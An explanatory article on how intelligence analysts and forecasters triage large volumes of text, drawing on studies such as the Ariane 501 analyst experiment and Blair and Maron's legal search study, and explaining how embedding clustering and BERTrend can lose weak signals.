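# Human judgement and AI-assisted triage in forecasting and intelligence work

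## From a mass of documents to a judgement: the steps and the terms

Intelligence analysts and forecasters make judgements about things that nobody can look up, such as what a foreign government intends, whether a disease will spread, or how likely a war is within the year. Most of their raw material is text, and for decades they have received more of it than they can read. They therefore need triage, which means deciding which items people will examine first, which later and which never. Software now does a growing share of this work, with tools ranging from simple keyword searches to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can label, summarise and score documents on instruction.

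*Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 2001) reports an American analyst's account of being given 24 hours to find everything known about the command and control structures of a country no analyst had ever monitored. His keyword search of a single in-house database returned 42,000 documents, and he estimated that he could scan 15,000 messages in a day. That would leave 27,000 unseen, nearly two thirds, even if he wrote nothing and searched nowhere else. His estimate is generous, since scanning 15,000 messages in 24 hours without sleep allows less than six seconds for each, enough to read a title and a date. The account rests on one man's recollection and his own estimate of his speed, and it predates modern AI, but the volume of text has not shrunk since.

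Software was already selecting what analysts read, even on quiet days. Patterson and her co-authors describe analysts who received hundreds of messages a day because the text matched a keyword "profile". Software can now do more of the selecting, and it is harder to see what a selection was based on.

### One report's way through the system

The work often starts with an intelligence requirement, a question that decision-makers have asked an intelligence body to answer. In *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community*, Block, Bookner and colleagues (2023) use the broader term "triggers" for whatever prompts an analyst to begin a task. They also asked analysts how much they have to reframe a request to find out what the requester really wants to know. The wording of the requirement matters because every later step involves judging documents against it.

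This section takes its example of a requirement from a real case. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) describes the International Biosecurity Intelligence System (IBIS), a web application that gathers news about animal, plant and marine health. IBIS picked up a report of oyster herpes virus on a British farm that had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Other material in the system showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and the Australian government began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

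Suppose the requirement is "How might oyster herpes virus reach Australian farms?" We can follow one invented document, a French trade newsletter's notice of a bankruptcy auction. Most of it concerns prices and a dispute over a lease, but one line mentions that a buyer in Tasmania bought the oyster trays.

Collection brings in the notice only if someone chose that newsletter as a source or picked search terms that match it. IBIS searches with general words such as "disease", "outbreak" and "dead" as well as the names of particular diseases, and an auction notice could easily contain none of them. Wintle and her co-authors add that useful material may be behind a paywall or on an internal network. If people look in the wrong places at this step, no later step can recover the documents they miss.

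The next step is to remove duplicates. Three websites carry the notice, and the software keeps one copy. It needs a rule for what counts as the same document, and a loose rule may discard the later version, to which an editor added the line about Tasmania. Keeping every copy can also mislead analysts. Patterson and colleagues watched experienced analysts treat descriptions from the same source as if they corroborated each other. A system that merges the copies but records where each one appeared reduces both risks.

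Tagging assigns documents to categories that people have fixed in advance, such as country, subject or type of source. The notice gets the tags "France" and "business", and perhaps "aquaculture". Tagging involves deciding which categories exist and which of them fit the text. If nobody has thought of second-hand trays as a route for the virus, there is no tag for that route.

Clustering groups documents by similarity, without categories fixed in advance. Software often does this by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. Our notice would probably be placed near other documents about bankruptcies and far from those about virology. The designer decides which kind of similarity counts and how fine the groups should be.

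Ranking orders the documents by a score, which might reflect how well the text matches the requirement, how recent it is, how reliable the source has been, or how urgent an LLM rates it. Whoever chooses these factors decides what comes first. The result is the queue, the ordered list of items given to an analyst. Filtering then removes documents that score below a cut-off, so nobody reads them. Setting the cut-off means deciding how much relevant material to risk losing in exchange for a shorter list.

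A person starts reading only at this stage. An analyst who knows the oyster trade notices the word "Tasmania" and decides whether the line is worth a phone call and whether it fits with what she has already seen. Assessment means weighing all such pieces together, which Patterson and her co-authors define as finding the best explanation for uncertain, contradictory and incomplete data. It can end in a warning, which tells a decision-maker that something may need action now, or in a probability, such as a 15% chance that the virus turns up on an Australian farm within a year. A probability lets people check later how good the forecaster's numbers are. A warning also reflects a judgement of how bad the outcome would be, so a 15% chance may justify a warning in this case but not in another.

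In practice, analysts move back and forth between these steps. Sorting a first batch of documents suggests new search terms, and the analyst goes back to collection. *Toward a Deeper Understanding of Data Analysis* reproduces a diagram by the psychologists Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card that shows the process as a loop with two parts. Foraging runs from raw sources to a file of evidence, and synthesis runs from that file to a hypothesis fit to present. Triage happens mostly during foraging, but it also affects synthesis because the analyst builds the hypothesis from whatever reached the file.

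### Relevance and importance

Relevance is whether a document bears on a stated question. Importance is how much knowing its contents would matter to a decision-maker. Every page of an eighty-page scientific review of oyster herpes virus is on the subject, but an official who already knows the science would do nothing differently on Monday after reading it. The auction notice is about a bankruptcy, but one line of it identifies a shipment for her to stop at the port.

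In hindsight, the line about the trays is relevant to the requirement, and a good enough relevance score would have caught it. But seeing its relevance depends on knowing that used equipment can carry the virus, and perhaps nobody has worked that out yet. A score based on the wording of the question, or on the document's main topic, will put the review near the top and the notice near the bottom.

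Patterson and her co-authors assembled roughly 2,000 documents for an experiment on a failed rocket launch, and the collection shows how large the gap between relevance and importance can be. About 60% of the documents contained information on the causes and impacts of the accident, but the investigators marked only nine as "high profit", meaning both on the topic and especially useful. Usefulness for answering a question is not quite the same as importance to a decision-maker. Still, a topic search alone would have left an analyst with some 1,200 candidates and no indication of which nine were high profit.

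Prioritisation means ranking questions, threats or documents by importance. In the computer-assisted scans that Wintle and colleagues describe, people first sort items by relevance, then flag the noteworthy ones, either because the evidence has grown or because the possible consequences are so severe that thin evidence is enough. They think choosing which issues to act on should be a separate, openly values-driven exercise with government or other organisations. Scanning and prioritisation are hard to keep separate in practice. Their own criteria for the shortlist include potential impact, which is a large part of importance, and in IBIS registered users promote an article to the home page if they deem it "important and relevant", so they make both judgements at once.

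The two judgements gave different results at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when an automated system found the right item but gave it a middling grade for seriousness. PBS's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?* reports that the HealthMap system at Boston Children's Hospital sent an alert about unidentified pneumonia cases in Wuhan late on 30 December 2019, the first public alert outside China. The system graded the seriousness at 3 out of 5, which may have been a defensible guess that night, given how many reports of strange pneumonia come to nothing. HealthMap's researchers also took days to recognise what they had, so the early detection did not lead to prompt attention.

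### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a selection picks out relevant documents. Precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that were selected. If 50 of 1,000 documents are relevant to the question, and the software selects 40 documents, 30 of them relevant, then precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%, because the selection left out 20 relevant documents. Some people who screen documents use "hit rate" to mean precision, but in signal detection and forecast verification it is the standard name for recall.

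A looser cut-off raises recall but lowers precision. If the software selects 200 documents and catches 45 of the 50 relevant ones, recall rises to 90%, precision drops to 22.5%, and the analyst reads 155 irrelevant documents instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on how serious a miss would be.

Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. An analyst can measure precision by reading the selected documents, but measuring recall also requires looking for relevant documents among the rejected ones, or at least in a random sample of them, and rejecting them was meant to save that work. An analyst who sees an on-topic queue therefore has evidence of good precision but almost none about recall.

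Both numbers count each relevant document as one, however important it is, so the review and the auction notice carry the same weight. Recall could be 90% whether the system missed five repetitive press releases or the one line that would have stopped the shipment.

### Horizon scanning and weak signals

In the steps so far, documents are measured against a question. Horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later, often has to begin without one. In *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning*, Amanatidou, Butter and colleagues (2012) distinguish two forms, which they used side by side in a European project on emerging science and technology.

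Exploratory scanning looks for new issues. The scanner chooses a broad domain, such as health care or energy, adds loose search words like "breakthrough" or "crisis", and collects a long list of observations. Experts pick out the promising ones before people or text-mining tools group them under possible issues. Issue-centred scanning watches known issues. It starts from what the project called a primary signal, a document that already gives a fairly complete account of a future development and its effects, and then searches for secondary signals that support that account or count against it. Amanatidou and colleagues compare exploratory scanning to generating hypotheses and issue-centred scanning to evaluating them. Monitoring new coasts for oyster herpes virus is issue-centred. Noticing for the first time that bankrupt farms export their trays, and that this could matter, is closer to exploratory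 scanning.

Both forms deal with weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a possible change. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) explains why these signs are hard to handle. Most data are noisy, so one odd item rarely justifies an alarm, and a very striking one makes people suspect an error in the data. Further evidence may be ambiguous too. Several weak signals that point the same way can add up to an emerging issue. A wild card, by contrast, is a sudden and improbable event with a very large impact.

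Many of the signals that experts select do not develop much. Wintle and her co-authors report that researchers revisited 15 topics that a conservation scan had identified in 2009 and judged that five had clearly grown in prominence and effect, six had developed moderately, three had not emerged and one had had little effect. Microplastic pollution was among the five, yet 77% of conservation organisations surveyed in 2010 had not heard of it. A score based on how much people were already writing about a subject would have ranked microplastics low at the time.

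Precision and recall fit issue-centred scanning reasonably well, because the issue defines what counts as relevant. Exploratory scanning has no agreed list of what the scanners should have found, at least until years later, and Wintle and her co-authors say that research on the missed issues is still needed. Before either kind of scanning begins, someone has to set the scope. Miles and colleagues regard human judgement as "inevitably central" at that step, because setting the scope involves goals, priorities and conflicts between values, and they limit AI there mostly to finding and summarising background material.

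### Four stages of automation

A finer scale than "manual" and "automatic" helps describe what a tool has taken over from a person. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separate four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They thought the choice mattered because automation changes the tasks people do as well as removing some of them.

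Most of the workflow fits easily. A program that fetches the French newsletter is acquiring information, and one that clusters it with other bankruptcy notices is analysing information. A tool that recommends warning the ports is selecting a decision, and if it sends the warning without anyone's approval, it is also carrying out the decision.

Ranking is hard to classify because it can have the same effect as a filter. It resembles an early-stage function in that it arranges information so that a person can decide, removes nothing, and leaves the analyst free to read in any order. But the man with 42,000 documents had time to scan only 15,000. If software sorts them by score and he starts at the top, he never reaches number 15,001, and he reads the same documents as he would with a filter set to keep 15,000. The only difference is that his available time sets the cut-off, so nobody has to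 choose or defend it. The ranking therefore only arranges information for the question about command structures, but it comes close to selecting the decision about what he reads.

How close depends on him. If he runs a second search, jumps to the middle of the list or opens a few low-scoring items at random, the order is only advice. He is less likely to do any of these if he is in a hurry or subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

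We cannot predict from the four stages which of these will happen. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber, another human-factors researcher, that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match what observers see. This is a serious objection to using the four stages to forecast human performance, but a much weaker one to the narrower use here, locating the decision that a tool makes.

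## How people choose what to read without automated triage

A machine-made queue should be compared with what people find using a search box and their own judgement. Reading everything would be a higher standard, but nobody can meet it when there is enough material to need triage. Two older studies, one of intelligence analysts and one of lawyers, measured how far people fall short of that standard.

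### Eight analysts and a failed rocket

The rocket-launch experiment by Patterson and colleagues comes close to showing intelligence triage as it happens. Ten professional analysts had to prepare a briefing on Ariane 501, the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded in June 1996. In response to a written question, they had to explain when the accident happened, why, and what its immediate impacts were. Most knew something about related subjects, but none had been following this rocket. Each had three to four hours, a collection of about 2,000 documents, and a program that searched for keywords and listed the results by title and date. The program could also sort by a relevance score, so some machine ranking was available, though analysts often sorted by date instead. They thought aloud as they worked while two investigators watched.

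The investigators left two of the ten out of their analysis. One had studied a different satellite failure, and the other did not finish because he relied on comparing printed documents and had no working printer.

The accident was a good test because the obvious guess about its cause was wrong. Launch failures usually have mechanical causes, but this one came from software engineers had reused from the slower Ariane 4. A speed value grew too large for the space the program reserved for it. Press accounts of the consequences also changed. Journalists first reported that the explosion had ended Cluster, a scientific programme that lost four satellites in it, but seven months later they reported that all four would be rebuilt. An analyst who read only the first week's coverage would get parts of the answer wrong.

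All eight analysts narrowed their searches, and none used a tactic that widened one. One began with a search that returned 725 documents, cut it to 419 by excluding anything from before June 1996, opened 28 and relied heavily on three. Across the group, the final searches returned 22 to 419 documents. The analysts opened 4 to 29 of these and based their briefings on one to four. Some said aloud that they should run another search but didn't, perhaps because each new query erased their marks and the way they had sorted the list.

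The investigators then divided the eight by whether they had relied on any of the nine "high profit" documents.

| Average per analyst | Relied on at least one of the nine (4 analysts) | Relied on none of the nine (4 analysts) |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 78 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Documents in the final search | 204 | 107 |
| Documents opened | 22 | 7 |
| High-profit documents opened | 3 | 0.5 |
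| Topics covered accurately, out of 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Inaccurate statements in the spoken briefing | 0 | 1.5 |

The paper reports an average of 11 accurate topics for the first group, but the four individual scores (5, 11, 12 and 8) average 9. Its tables also list two high-profit documents opened by one analyst in that group, while the text gives six, which would raise the group's average from three to four.

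All eight analysts missed some of the nine high-profit documents without realising it. If every final search had returned all nine, the eight lists would have contained 72 high-profit entries in total. According to the paper's tables, they contained 43, and the analysts opened 14 of those. The searches therefore missed 29 entries, and the analysts passed over another 29 when choosing among titles. One analyst's search returned eight of the nine documents, but that analyst opened none of them.

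Titles and dates were little help in choosing what to read. "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board findings" was a one-paragraph abstract with little information. "Board faults Ariane 5 software", which appeared four days later, was one of the nine. The analysts generally recognised a good document once they had opened it, and they relied on it.

### What the comparison can support

Patterson and colleagues think persistence best explains the difference between the two groups, because people who spent longer and opened more documents were more likely to come across the good ones. In *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (1999), a fuller account of the same experiment, Patterson, Roth and Woods considered nine other explanations, including search skill, years of experience and prior knowledge, and found little support for any of them. They also warned that their statistics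 were only suggestive, since they had few participants, did not control the conditions tightly and ran several tests on the same data.

With four people on each side, a test can detect only a very large difference, so the rival explanations cannot be ruled out. Prior knowledge seems the strongest of these. Two of the four analysts who did well already knew that the fault lay in reused software. One of those two searched for "software" and "guidance", got a short list of 66 documents, and opened five of the nine. Nobody in the other group knew about the software fault beforehand, and one had assumed a problem with propulsion.

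The difference in errors between the groups is also less clear-cut than the averages suggest. Three analysts made all six inaccurate statements. The fourth member of their group worked for 27 minutes, opened no high-profit documents and made no inaccurate statements. The better group's count of zero covers only spoken briefings. One of its members also wrote a briefing, in which he wrongly reported that the Cluster programme had ended.

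One analyst's session supports the persistence explanation in a way that the group averages can't, because his experience was the same before and after he read more. He opened four documents and reported that a mechanical fault had destroyed the rocket, although one of the four mentioned a software failure. He rated his confidence at 3 out of 5 and said he would stop there if someone needed the answer quickly. When the investigators asked him to show how he would become more confident, he kept reading, found the software fault and corrected himself. (He also read one report three times and could not remember whether he had seen it before.) This is a single case, and he continued only because someone asked him to, but more reading is the most likely reason for his better answer.

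The sessions allowed three to four hours, but none of the eight analysts spent more than 96 minutes on the analysis. They generally chose to stop when they could say something about each part of the question, and they treated the briefing as a minor one that did not justify more work. They based their confidence on the quality of their sources and on whether the documents agreed. The analyst who made the most inaccurate statements, three, said he was very confident because everybody agreed. None of the eight mentioned checking for later updates, which is how that analyst came to report wrongly that the Cluster programme was over.

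The tools were from the 1990s, and a better interface could remove some of these obstacles, for instance by keeping an analyst's place between searches or showing two documents side by side. The analyst would still have to judge how much he had missed, and the evidence from the lawyers is much better on that question.

### How much the lawyers thought they had found

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied how the defence in a large corporate lawsuit searched a database of nearly 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages. Two lawyers wrote requests for information, two paralegals turned the requests into searches, and the lawyers judged the results and asked for further searches. The lawyers had said at the outset that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each issue, and a search ended only when the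 lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied it had found that share.

On average, the searches found 20% of the relevant documents. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7% across the 40 requests the researchers measured. The 20% average is an upper bound, because they looked for missed documents only in the parts of the database where they expected to find them.

Average precision was 79%, so about four out of five documents that reached the lawyers were relevant. High precision could make a set of documents seem complete, so Blair and Maron looked for signs that it had misled the lawyers. Precision was somewhat higher, at 85.4%, for the requests where the first set of documents satisfied the lawyer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Blair and Maron also could not attribute the low recall to the paralegals. When a lawyer repeated five of the searches, average recall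 was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals on the same five, and that difference was not significant either.

The searches missed relevant documents mainly because people described the same event in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the relevant names. People who were critical of what had happened called it an accident, but those who were involved, and who might have been to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. The search therefore did worst at finding documents by the people whose words might matter most in court. On another request, the researchers started from three search terms that had worked and found 26 more that turned up further relevant documents.

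Narrowing a search by requiring more words makes this worse. Suppose that each of five words appears in 70% of the relevant documents, independently of the others. A search that requires all five then returns 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron get less than 3% because they also assume only a 70% chance that the searcher thinks of each word, which makes ten factors of 0.7 instead of five. Words on the same subject tend to occur together, so real searches usually miss fewer relevant documents than either calculation predicts. But adding a required word can never raise recall, and the Ariane analysts most often cut their lists to a readable length by requiring more words.

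The baseline is how much the searchers and the software found together, so it does not matter which of them was to blame for what they missed. The software did let users widen a search. Salton (1986) describes how a user could supply a list of synonyms, and a search for one word would then cover the rest. But the user still had to think of "unfortunate situation" first, which Blair and Maron compare to buying a combination lock from a firm that tells you to find the combination yourself.

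The study covered one lawsuit with two lawyers, and the software matched exact words. Embedding search eases the vocabulary problem because it can match texts that do not share the key word, so searchers today may find more than a fifth of what they need. The overconfidence seems more likely to persist, because it came from seeing only the documents that the search returned. The lawyers were very good at judging those documents, and when the researchers gave them some documents a second time without telling them, their verdicts were almost perfectly consistent.

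### How expert groups set priorities

In both studies one or two people decided what to read, and nobody routinely checked what they had passed over. Groups that scan for emerging issues use a more formal process derived from the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements privately, learn what the others think, and then judge again. Wintle and colleagues describe the version that conservation scientists use for an annual scan. They give their reasons for some of the steps, and the purpose of the others is clear enough.

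About 25 experts from around the world spend several months searching separately through papers, reports, websites and conferences. Each then emails a facilitator short summaries of two to five issues. Because they search alone, the first person to speak can't set the direction for everyone. Inviting people from different places who think differently is meant to offset the habits each brings to the search.

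The facilitator circulates the summaries without names, and everyone scores them anonymously based on novelty, plausibility and potential impact. Anonymity keeps a junior researcher's idea from being measured against a professor's reputation and lets people give a colleague's idea a low score without embarrassment.

The top-scoring issues form a shortlist about twice as long as the final list will be. Each participant then investigates roughly five issues that other people submitted, looking for evidence on both sides, so that at least two or three people examine every issue. The facilitator usually gives each issue to non-specialists, hoping they will have fewer preconceptions. Specialists can add what they know at the next step, a workshop where the whole group discusses each issue, still without knowing who proposed it, and considers whether it is new or an old problem under a new name.

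Wintle and colleagues have seen in their own exercises that participants tend to favour issues that are important but already well known. They recommend firm chairing and asking each person whether they had heard of the issue before, so that the group can drop the familiar ones. After the discussion, everyone scores the issues again in private, so they can change their minds without doing so in front of the most forceful speakers. The group then publishes the top 15 issues.

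The procedure addresses some of the weaknesses that the Ariane analysts showed. Someone other than the finder has to look for contrary evidence, and nobody can stop simply because the first few documents agree. Wintle and colleagues report that Delphi groups make better forecasts and judgements than ordinary meetings. Hardly anyone has checked whether the scans catch the right issues, so that is much less certain. The group can score only what its members submit, so it can't know about an issue that none of them came across, just as the lawyers didn't know about the missing 80%.

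Averaging the scores can also hide disagreement. Suppose ten of the 25 participants give an issue 9 out of 10 and the other fifteen give it 3. The average is 5.4, the same as for an issue that everybody finds mildly interesting. Such splits should be expected for weak signals. Wintle and colleagues suggest measuring how far the scorers agree, which would reveal the split, but someone must then decide whether ten alarmed experts are enough.

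It is also slow, taking 25 people months to produce a list of 15 issues. The list is short partly because a busy policy-maker may read only 15 to 20 half-page summaries. That pace suits an annual scan, but an analyst who receives hundreds of messages a day has to do most of the choosing in seconds and without a second scorer.

### The Phoenix memo and hindsight

Triage in an organisation involves choosing what to read and also deciding whether a colleague's report deserves attention ahead of other work. The best-known failure of this second kind began on 10 July 2001, when Kenneth Williams, an FBI special agent in Phoenix, wrote a memo to colleagues. According to *The FBI's Handling of the Phoenix Electronic Communication*, he believed that Osama bin Laden was coordinating an effort to send students to American civil aviation colleges. Nine weeks later, hijackers with flight training flew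 airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, examined allegations that the bureau had failed to act on the memo's warning. In the last chapter, *Recommendations and Conclusions*, the inspector general found both individual and systemic failures. Before the attacks, the FBI had no effective analytical programme and was poorly organised to share information with the rest of the intelligence community in time. These problems significantly affected how it handled the memo.

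Any sensible search for bin Laden or flight schools would have returned the memo. The difficulty was prioritizing it, which required someone with the time and authority to compare it with everything else on the desk and put it near the top.

The memo looks unmistakable now. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained why such documents seem so clear in hindsight. She called evidence that points to a particular danger a signal, and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory material around it noise. American officials had plenty of signals before the Japanese attack in 1941, but each arrived among reports that pointed elsewhere and seemed just as believable. After the attack, the signals were easy to pick out because everyone knew which danger they had pointed to.

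The same happens with the Phoenix memo. Suppose it was one of 500 equally worrying reports the FBI received that summer. Someone who knows about 11 September can find the right one in a minute, but in July an official would have had to follow up all 500 to be sure of including it. We remember this memo because of the attacks and have forgotten the warnings that came to nothing. To judge how badly the FBI set its priorities, we would need to know what other reports it received and how they looked at the time.

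Wohlstetter's point about hindsight shows why it is unfair to blame an official for not foreseeing the plot from one memo. It has much less bearing on the finding about analysis, because an auditor in June 2001 could already have seen that the bureau had no effective way to weigh such reports against each other.

Hindsight can also bias tests of software on past disasters, because researchers know which document mattered and can easily write a query or an instruction that happens to favour it. A fair test would give the analysts and the program all the documents available at the time, including false alarms, and count how many each ranked above the one that turned out to matter.

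## Clustering and tagging by machine: what they show and what they hide

An analyst who knows what she is looking for can search for it. If she has 1,000 unread reports and no particular question, software that sorts them into groups gives her somewhere to start. The software forms these groups by doing arithmetic on the texts, and much of what the groups hide results from how that arithmetic works.

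### From a text to a labelled group

Most recent systems begin with an embedding model, a neural network that gives each text an embedding of several hundred numbers. We can picture the embedding as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two arrows, a and b, agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows, and dividing by it removes the effect of length, so only direction counts. A result of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

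Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, the first for disease and the second for trade. A scientific review of oyster herpes virus might be (5, 0), a report of an outbreak on a farm that had bought used equipment might be (4, 3), and the notice of the bankruptcy auction might be (0, 5). Each arrow has length 5. The similarity of the review and the outbreak report is (5×4 + 0×3) / 25, or 0.8. For the outbreak report and the auction notice it is (4×0 + 3×5) / 25, or 0.6, and for the review and the notice it is 0. Software that had to pair the outbreak report with one of the others would therefore pair it with the review. The numbers in a real embedding don't have readable meanings like these, so an analyst would struggle to find out why two reports were grouped together.

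The result also depends on which words go into the model. *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers* (Zve, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2026) embedded only the title and opening paragraph of each news article, so a line further down about a buyer in Tasmania would have had no effect. *BERTrend* (Boutaleb, Picault and Grosjean, 2024) split long documents into paragraphs and embedded each one separately, which gives a single odd paragraph a better chance of standing out. But it also discarded any text with fewer than 100 Latin characters, because such fragments are often the ends of articles or incomplete sentences. A one-line paragraph about the trays would probably have been discarded too.

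Next, the software reduces each list to far fewer numbers, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, distances between points tend to become alike and crowded regions are hard to find. A common method, UMAP, finds each text's nearest neighbours and then searches for an arrangement in fewer dimensions that keeps them close. Boutaleb and colleagues used 5 dimensions and Zve and colleagues used 20. The maps that analysts see on a screen have only two, so two dots that touch on the map may be some way apart in the space where the software formed the groups.

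The grouping itself often uses a method called HDBSCAN, which looks for crowded regions. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) sets out the distance it uses:

d(a, b) = max{ ordinary distance from a to b, core(a), core(b) }

Here core(a) is the distance from text a to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the user chooses k. Two texts count as close only if they are near each other and each has enough other texts around it. The program links all the texts by their shortest connections, then removes the links, longest first, splitting the collection into ever smaller groups. It keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of distances and labels texts that belong to no group as outliers, with the number −1.

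Each group then needs a name. BERTopic, a widely used program that chains these steps together, picks out words that are frequent in the group and rare elsewhere. Some systems add an LLM at this point. In *TopicProphet* (2025), for example, GPT-4 wrote a topic label for each group from its 20 most frequent keywords, without being given the documents.

### Older topic models and fixed lists

Before embeddings became common, the standard tool was Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), which works from word counts. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with probabilities, then searches for the topics that best account for the words. The user must set the number of topics in advance. Boutaleb and colleagues consider this a weakness for detecting new subjects, along with LDA's failure to use the context that embeddings capture.

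LDA does have one advantage for our auction notice. It could describe the notice as 90% bankruptcy and 10% oyster farming, while HDBSCAN normally puts each text in one group or none. But LDA leaves no document unassigned, so it describes each one using the topics it has, however badly they fit.

Tagging, unlike clustering, starts with categories that people choose. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) describes a tagger for research papers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The tagger learned from a repository where authors label their own papers and editors check the labels. It uses a paper's title and abstract to predict whether the paper is about subjects such as robotics or computer vision, and it can tag only papers that have both in English.

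A tagger is much easier to check than a set of clusters. A person can tag 100 reports by hand and compare the results with the machine's to calculate precision and recall for each tag. The categories also stay the same from month to month, so an analyst can compare counts over time. However, the choice of tags can skew the results. Probasco and Schoeberl used their tagger to keep only groups of papers in which at least half were about AI, and they suspect that this tilted the selection towards basic research and away from applications.

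Boutaleb and colleagues propose a looser kind of tagging. An expert writes a short description of a subject, and the software collects every document whose embedding is similar enough to the description's. Boutaleb and colleagues use a low cut-off of 0.45 because an expert watching for something new can describe it only vaguely. The method needs no training examples, but someone still has to think of the subject.

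### How the settings change the groups

The number of groups HDBSCAN finds depends heavily on the smallest group size the user allows. Because the algorithm works out the number itself, the result can still look like a discovery about the documents. The study of LLM conversations that gives the HDBSCAN formula set the minimum size well above the default to get broad topics rather than fragments. Boutaleb and colleagues set it to two, the lowest possible, to catch subjects early. Neither choice is wrong, but an analyst who sees "40 topics" on a screen should know that another setting might have produced 400.

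Systems that follow topics over time also need a setting for how similar a new group must be to an old one to count as the same topic. Boutaleb and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.5 to 0.6, a few very large topics absorbed much of the rest. At 0.8 and above, the software produced so many tiny topics that trends were hard to see. They chose 0.7 and warn that other collections may need different values.

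The results also depend on the choice of embedding model, which a team using only one model would not see. Zve and colleagues ran the same procedure with 11 models on 1,616 French articles about hydrogen energy. They were looking for forerunners, articles that fitted no group on the day they appeared but joined a group that formed later. The models often disagreed: 544 articles were counted as forerunners by at least one model, 83 by at least four, and only six by at least eight.

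### Three new reports among a thousand

Suppose that 1,000 reports arrive and three of them describe something nobody has reported before, bankrupt oyster farms selling their trays abroad. The analyst has set both the minimum group size and k to ten. The three reports are very similar, at a distance of 0.1 from each other, but the tenth-nearest neighbour of each is 0.7 away, among ordinary reports of bankruptcies. The formula above sets the distance between any two of the three to the largest of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, so the software treats them as 0.7 apart. Their closeness, the only thing that might have shown a pattern, no longer affects the result.

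Three reports are too few to form their own group, which needs at least ten. If the bankruptcy reports are spread out enough for a distance of 0.7 to be normal among them, the three join that group, and the analyst sees 63 reports under "insolvency, auction, creditors" instead of 60. If the bankruptcy reports are more tightly packed, the three become outliers, along with every other report that fits no group. Boutaleb and colleagues describe both outcomes as ways that weak signals get lost.

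It is better for the reports to become outliers than to join a large group, because the −1 at least marks them as unusual. The map of science that Probasco and Schoeberl used, which groups papers by citations rather than wording, has a similar problem. The center redraws the groups only every two years, so very new research can sit inside an older group until the next update.

The analyst could set the minimum group size to three and k to two. The software would then count the three reports as close and could put them in their own group. But 1,000 reports could produce as many as 333 groups, and most of the small ones would be trivial. She would then have to triage the groups as well, and there would be no particular reason for the new group to be near the top.

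Analysts who monitor known subjects can often ignore the outliers, because the reports that matter to them mostly resemble earlier ones. Those scanning for new subjects can't ignore them, because a new subject starts with too few documents to form a group. There may also be too many outliers for a quick look to be enough. For 1,235 of the 1,616 articles in the hydrogen collection, at least one of the 11 models left the article outside every group on the day it appeared. Reading every article that any model left out would therefore mean reading about three quarters of the collection.

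### Finding the outliers that become topics

In an earlier study with a different team, Zve looked at what becomes of outliers. *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models* (Zve, Icard and colleagues, 2025) followed 102 French articles about a dispute over an energy company's plan for a research centre on a university campus. The team regrouped the articles each month as new ones arrived. On average across nine embedding models, 80% of outliers later joined a group.

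That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes outliers that joined existing groups, and gaps between articles tend to fill as a collection on one dispute grows. Words typical of the outliers that joined a group included "cabinet", "total" and "lobbying", which the researchers connect with institutional support for the project. Words typical of those that never joined included "greenpeace", "militant" and other terms connected with opposition. This is one small collection, but a team that discarded persistent outliers from it would have lost more of the critics than of the supporters.

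Boutaleb and colleagues built BERTrend, a system that looks for growth in small groups of documents. It groups the documents from each short period (two days for news) and merges each group with the most similar earlier topic if their similarity is at least 0.7. A topic's popularity is the number of documents it has gathered. If a topic gains no documents in a period, the system multiplies its popularity by e^(−0.01 × t²), where t is the number of days since its last new document. The system labels topics in the bottom tenth for popularity "noise" and those in the top half "strong". It labels a topic in between a "weak signal" if its popularity has been rising and "noise" if it has been falling.

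A news topic's popularity falls slowly at first and then faster. A topic with 20 documents and no new ones has a popularity of about 19 after two days, 11 after six and 2 after ten. A subject that one trade paper covers every fortnight would fall almost to zero between articles. The label therefore depends on how quickly people write about a subject, and the formula includes no measure of how much the subject would matter.

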